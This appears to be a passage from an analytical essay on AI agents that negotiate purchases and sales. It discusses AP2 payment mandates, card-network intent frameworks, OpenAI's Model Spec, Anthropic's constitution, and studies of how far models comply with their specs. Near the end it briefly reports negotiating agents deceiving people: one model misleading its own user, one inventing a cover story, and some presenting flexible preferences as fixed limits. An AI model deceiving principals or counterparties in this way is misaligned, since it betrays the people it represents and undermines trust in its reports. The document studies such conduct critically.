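The baker who needed flour at no more than $0.90 per kg could express some of her wishes as AP2 limits. Her firm contract costs $18,000 a year, or $1,500 a month.

| What the baker might want to settle | What version 0.2 provides |
|---|---|
| Whom she buys from | A list of permitted merchants |
| What she buys, and how much | A list of acceptable products, with quantities |
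| The most she pays each month | A range for each payment, here up to $1,500 |
| The most she pays in a year | A budget for repeated payments, here $18,000 |
| When she pays | An earliest and a latest date |
| A right to cancel at mid-year | No standard constraint |
| The lowest price the supplier would accept | No standard constraint |

The supplier's other offer, at $0.93 with a right to cancel, comes to $1,550 a month. The payment check would reject it, although that contract was cheaper for her on average. AP2 treats a breach of the limits as a final error, so the agent would have to ask her for a new mandate. But if the merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets a condition, it can ask her to approve the purchase herself.

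Developers can define new constraints, as long as they specify how to check them. Software that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, so a "right to cancel" constraint would work only with merchants who had adopted it. A constraint requiring the best available price would be much harder to define, because the supplier would have to reveal the lowest price he would take.

In the documentation's sample purchase, the user gives the agent a one-hour mandate to spend up to $200 on a pair of gold trainers, and the agent buys them for $199. Every check succeeds, but the record doesn't show whether the agent tried to pay less. In the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, these checks would have stopped the shopping agents that exceeded their budgets, but not the ones that bargained less hard because they had money to spare. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes agents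 as deciding "if, when, and how to transact" within preset rules, which leaves most of the bargaining to them.

The standard constraints also serve only buyers. They give the bicycle owner no way to record that her negotiator may not sell below $170, though a marketplace could easily build such a check.

Other companies' plans also favour precise instructions. American Express says it will protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026), claims may fail if the customer's intent was subjective, as with "best" or "really nice". So a customer who wrote "no more than $200" could prove an agent's mistake, while one who relied on its judgement might bear the loss. This gives customers a financial reason to choose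 tight instructions even where a negotiator with more freedom would do better.

Most of this is still at an early stage. American Express's framework for recording instructions had no live integrations when the company published it in October 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants and card companies don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and the software company Sierra are developing for agents that deal with businesses, is cruder than AP2. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, the customer chooses between read-only and write access, and limits on specific actions may be added later.

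### OpenAI's order of authority

Ordinary code can check a payment, but a mandate works during the talks only if the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should treat instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the core of the Spec is a Chain of Command for instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. When these conflict, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* calls an earlier version a five-level "deontological" chain, meaning that the model follows rules about rank instead of judging each case by its likely results.

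OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. This makes the model something like a delegate with several superiors. If a baker uses a bargaining app, she is the user and the app's maker is the developer. Suppose the maker has told the model to close every deal within ten messages, while she wants to hold out. The maker's instruction outranks hers, and she may never see it. A company that builds its own negotiator has more control, because it writes the developer's instructions itself.

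Rank also depends on how the developer arranges the conversation. If a seller's agent talks to buyers in a chat window, the "user" may be the buyer, while the seller's instructions come through the developer. The seller is still the principal in the ordinary sense, but a developer who mistook the user for the principal could give the buyer influence over the seller's negotiator.

For longer tasks, OpenAI expects the model to fill in details while controlling side effects. The Spec also requires an agreed scope of autonomy: which smaller goals the model may pursue, what costs it may incur and when it must stop and ask. In bargaining terms, this gives the negotiator discretion but not independence.

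A developer's published rule that a model should stay within its scope doesn't guarantee that the model will. A principal who gives tight instructions therefore still has to choose a representative that reliably follows them. She can't secure this by adding another instruction, because a negotiator that ignores her other instructions may ignore that one too.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

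Anthropic puts more weight on values. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it compares clear rules with case-by-case judgement. Rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative person to argue away. But nobody can foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose. This argument against rules is close to Burke's objection to deciding before the discussion.

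Anthropic generally prefers to rely on a model's judgement rather than firm rules. It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very serious, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A seller's price floor seems to meet the last condition, because the buyer gains whenever he can persuade the negotiator to accept less. Even a principal who shares Anthropic's preference for judgement therefore has a good reason to make her floor a rule.

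The constitution combines both models of representation in three layers:

- A short list of hard constraints forbids things such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. None of them concerns ordinary bargaining.
- Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (the businesses that build products on it) and from users, and generally trusts them in that order.
- Settled values, including honesty and care for people's interests, guide how Claude interprets those instructions and what it does when they run out.

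The third layer gives the negotiator less independence than it might seem to. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to voice disagreement rather than overrule them. If the bicycle owner insists on holding out for $200, Claude should tell her that $180 is probably the best offer she'll get, and then hold out. If it won't do part of a task, it should say so openly rather than quietly do the work badly. So Claude's values are meant mainly to guide how it uses its discretion. In Rehfeld's terms it resembles an instructed trustee, in that it uses its own judgement because its developer has told it to, but it is supposed to defer to the principal on matters that are hers to decide.

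According to a passage on negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. This answers the worry that a negotiator with good values would behave like Burke's member of Parliament and take $20 off the owner's price because the buyer is short of money.

The standard of honesty is stricter than many human negotiators would accept. Claude should basically never lie to or mislead anyone, even with white lies or selective true statements, though it may withhold information. It can refuse to reveal that the owner would take $170, but it shouldn't claim that $180 is her minimum. Agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit, which a negotiator that followed the constitution would never do.

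This model would therefore be the wrong choice for an owner who wants her negotiator to bluff. She might still gain from its honesty, because buyers who believed that it never lied would believe it when it truthfully mentioned another offer of $190. But they would need to know which model they were dealing with and have evidence that it kept to its honesty standard.

### Choosing a negotiator by its published values

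In Mansbridge's selection model, the principal has to identify a candidate who already has suitable motives. Published values could help her do this. Anyone can read the constitution, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the company was putting a version of the Spec into the public domain, so other developers can reuse it.

These documents are too general to settle many of the questions that matter in a sale. The baker can learn that Claude is supposed to be honest and to care about her interests, but not whether it would pay three cents a kilo to avoid being tied to a contract, or how long it would wait for a better price. Two negotiators could both fully follow the constitution and sign different flour contracts. If she uses an app, its maker's instructions will also affect the result, and the maker may not publish them.

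In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether 16 models from six developers followed more than 100 statements from their developers' guidelines. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Models wrote the test questions and judged the answers, so some apparent breaches may be judging errors.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios in which they had to favour one legitimate principle over another. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 of these scenarios, and OpenAI's models broke the Spec much more often in those than in the rest. A negotiator faces such conflicts all the time, for example between getting the owner a good price and being considerate to a buyer who has misjudged what the bicycle is worth. Published principles seem to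 predict a model's conduct least well in such conflicts. The researchers deliberately looked for hard cases, however, so their figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Neither study involved a negotiation. The closest evidence comes from bargaining experiments that weren't designed to test a developer's document. Claude Haiku 4.5 often misled its own user in Pan and colleagues' experiment, and an agent in Project Deal made up a story about a house move. Both would breach the constitution's standard of honesty, but Anthropic released these models before it published the constitution, so they aren't a fair test of it. A fair test would have current models from several developers bargain under identical prompts and score them on what each developer had promised. Until someone runs one, a principal learns more from a model's record in practice sales than from its developer's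 account of its values.

A record of practice sales may not hold after a model update. Li and Shi note that Claude Opus 4.8 was worse at negotiating than Opus 4.7. Both models came after the constitution, and a principal would not have learned from the published values that her negotiator was about to become a softer bargainer. She would have to repeat her practice sales with every new model. She also cannot insist on keeping the old one. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the power to shut the agent down, and notes that a customer may hold the first while the vendor holds the second.

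If she wants to change supplier, the platform where she trades may prevent it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) asks who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a user's account. If the platform decides, it can exclude an agent after the user has spent time describing her preferences and learning to monitor it. Users who foresee this will put less effort into both. The baker, for instance, has little reason to run fifty practice purchases if her supplier's website may block the negotiator she picks. If users decide, they avoid this problem, but agent providers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people.

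Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, in which a platform can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets set standards, such as clear authorisation, revocability and auditable records. They base this on a theoretical model and illustrative simulations, not on observed markets. The standards concern safety and accountability, so a certified agent could still bargain badly.

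AP2 lets each merchant decide whether to deal only with agents it trusts. It offers two ways to establish that a mandate is genuine, and the choice between them affects how easily a user can switch agents. Merchants and payment companies can trust the agent's provider to have obtained the user's consent, but then they need a relationship with every provider. Or they can rely on a credential issued to the user by someone else, such as a bank. The user can then use it to authorise many different agents, including one from a small provider that the merchant has never heard of.
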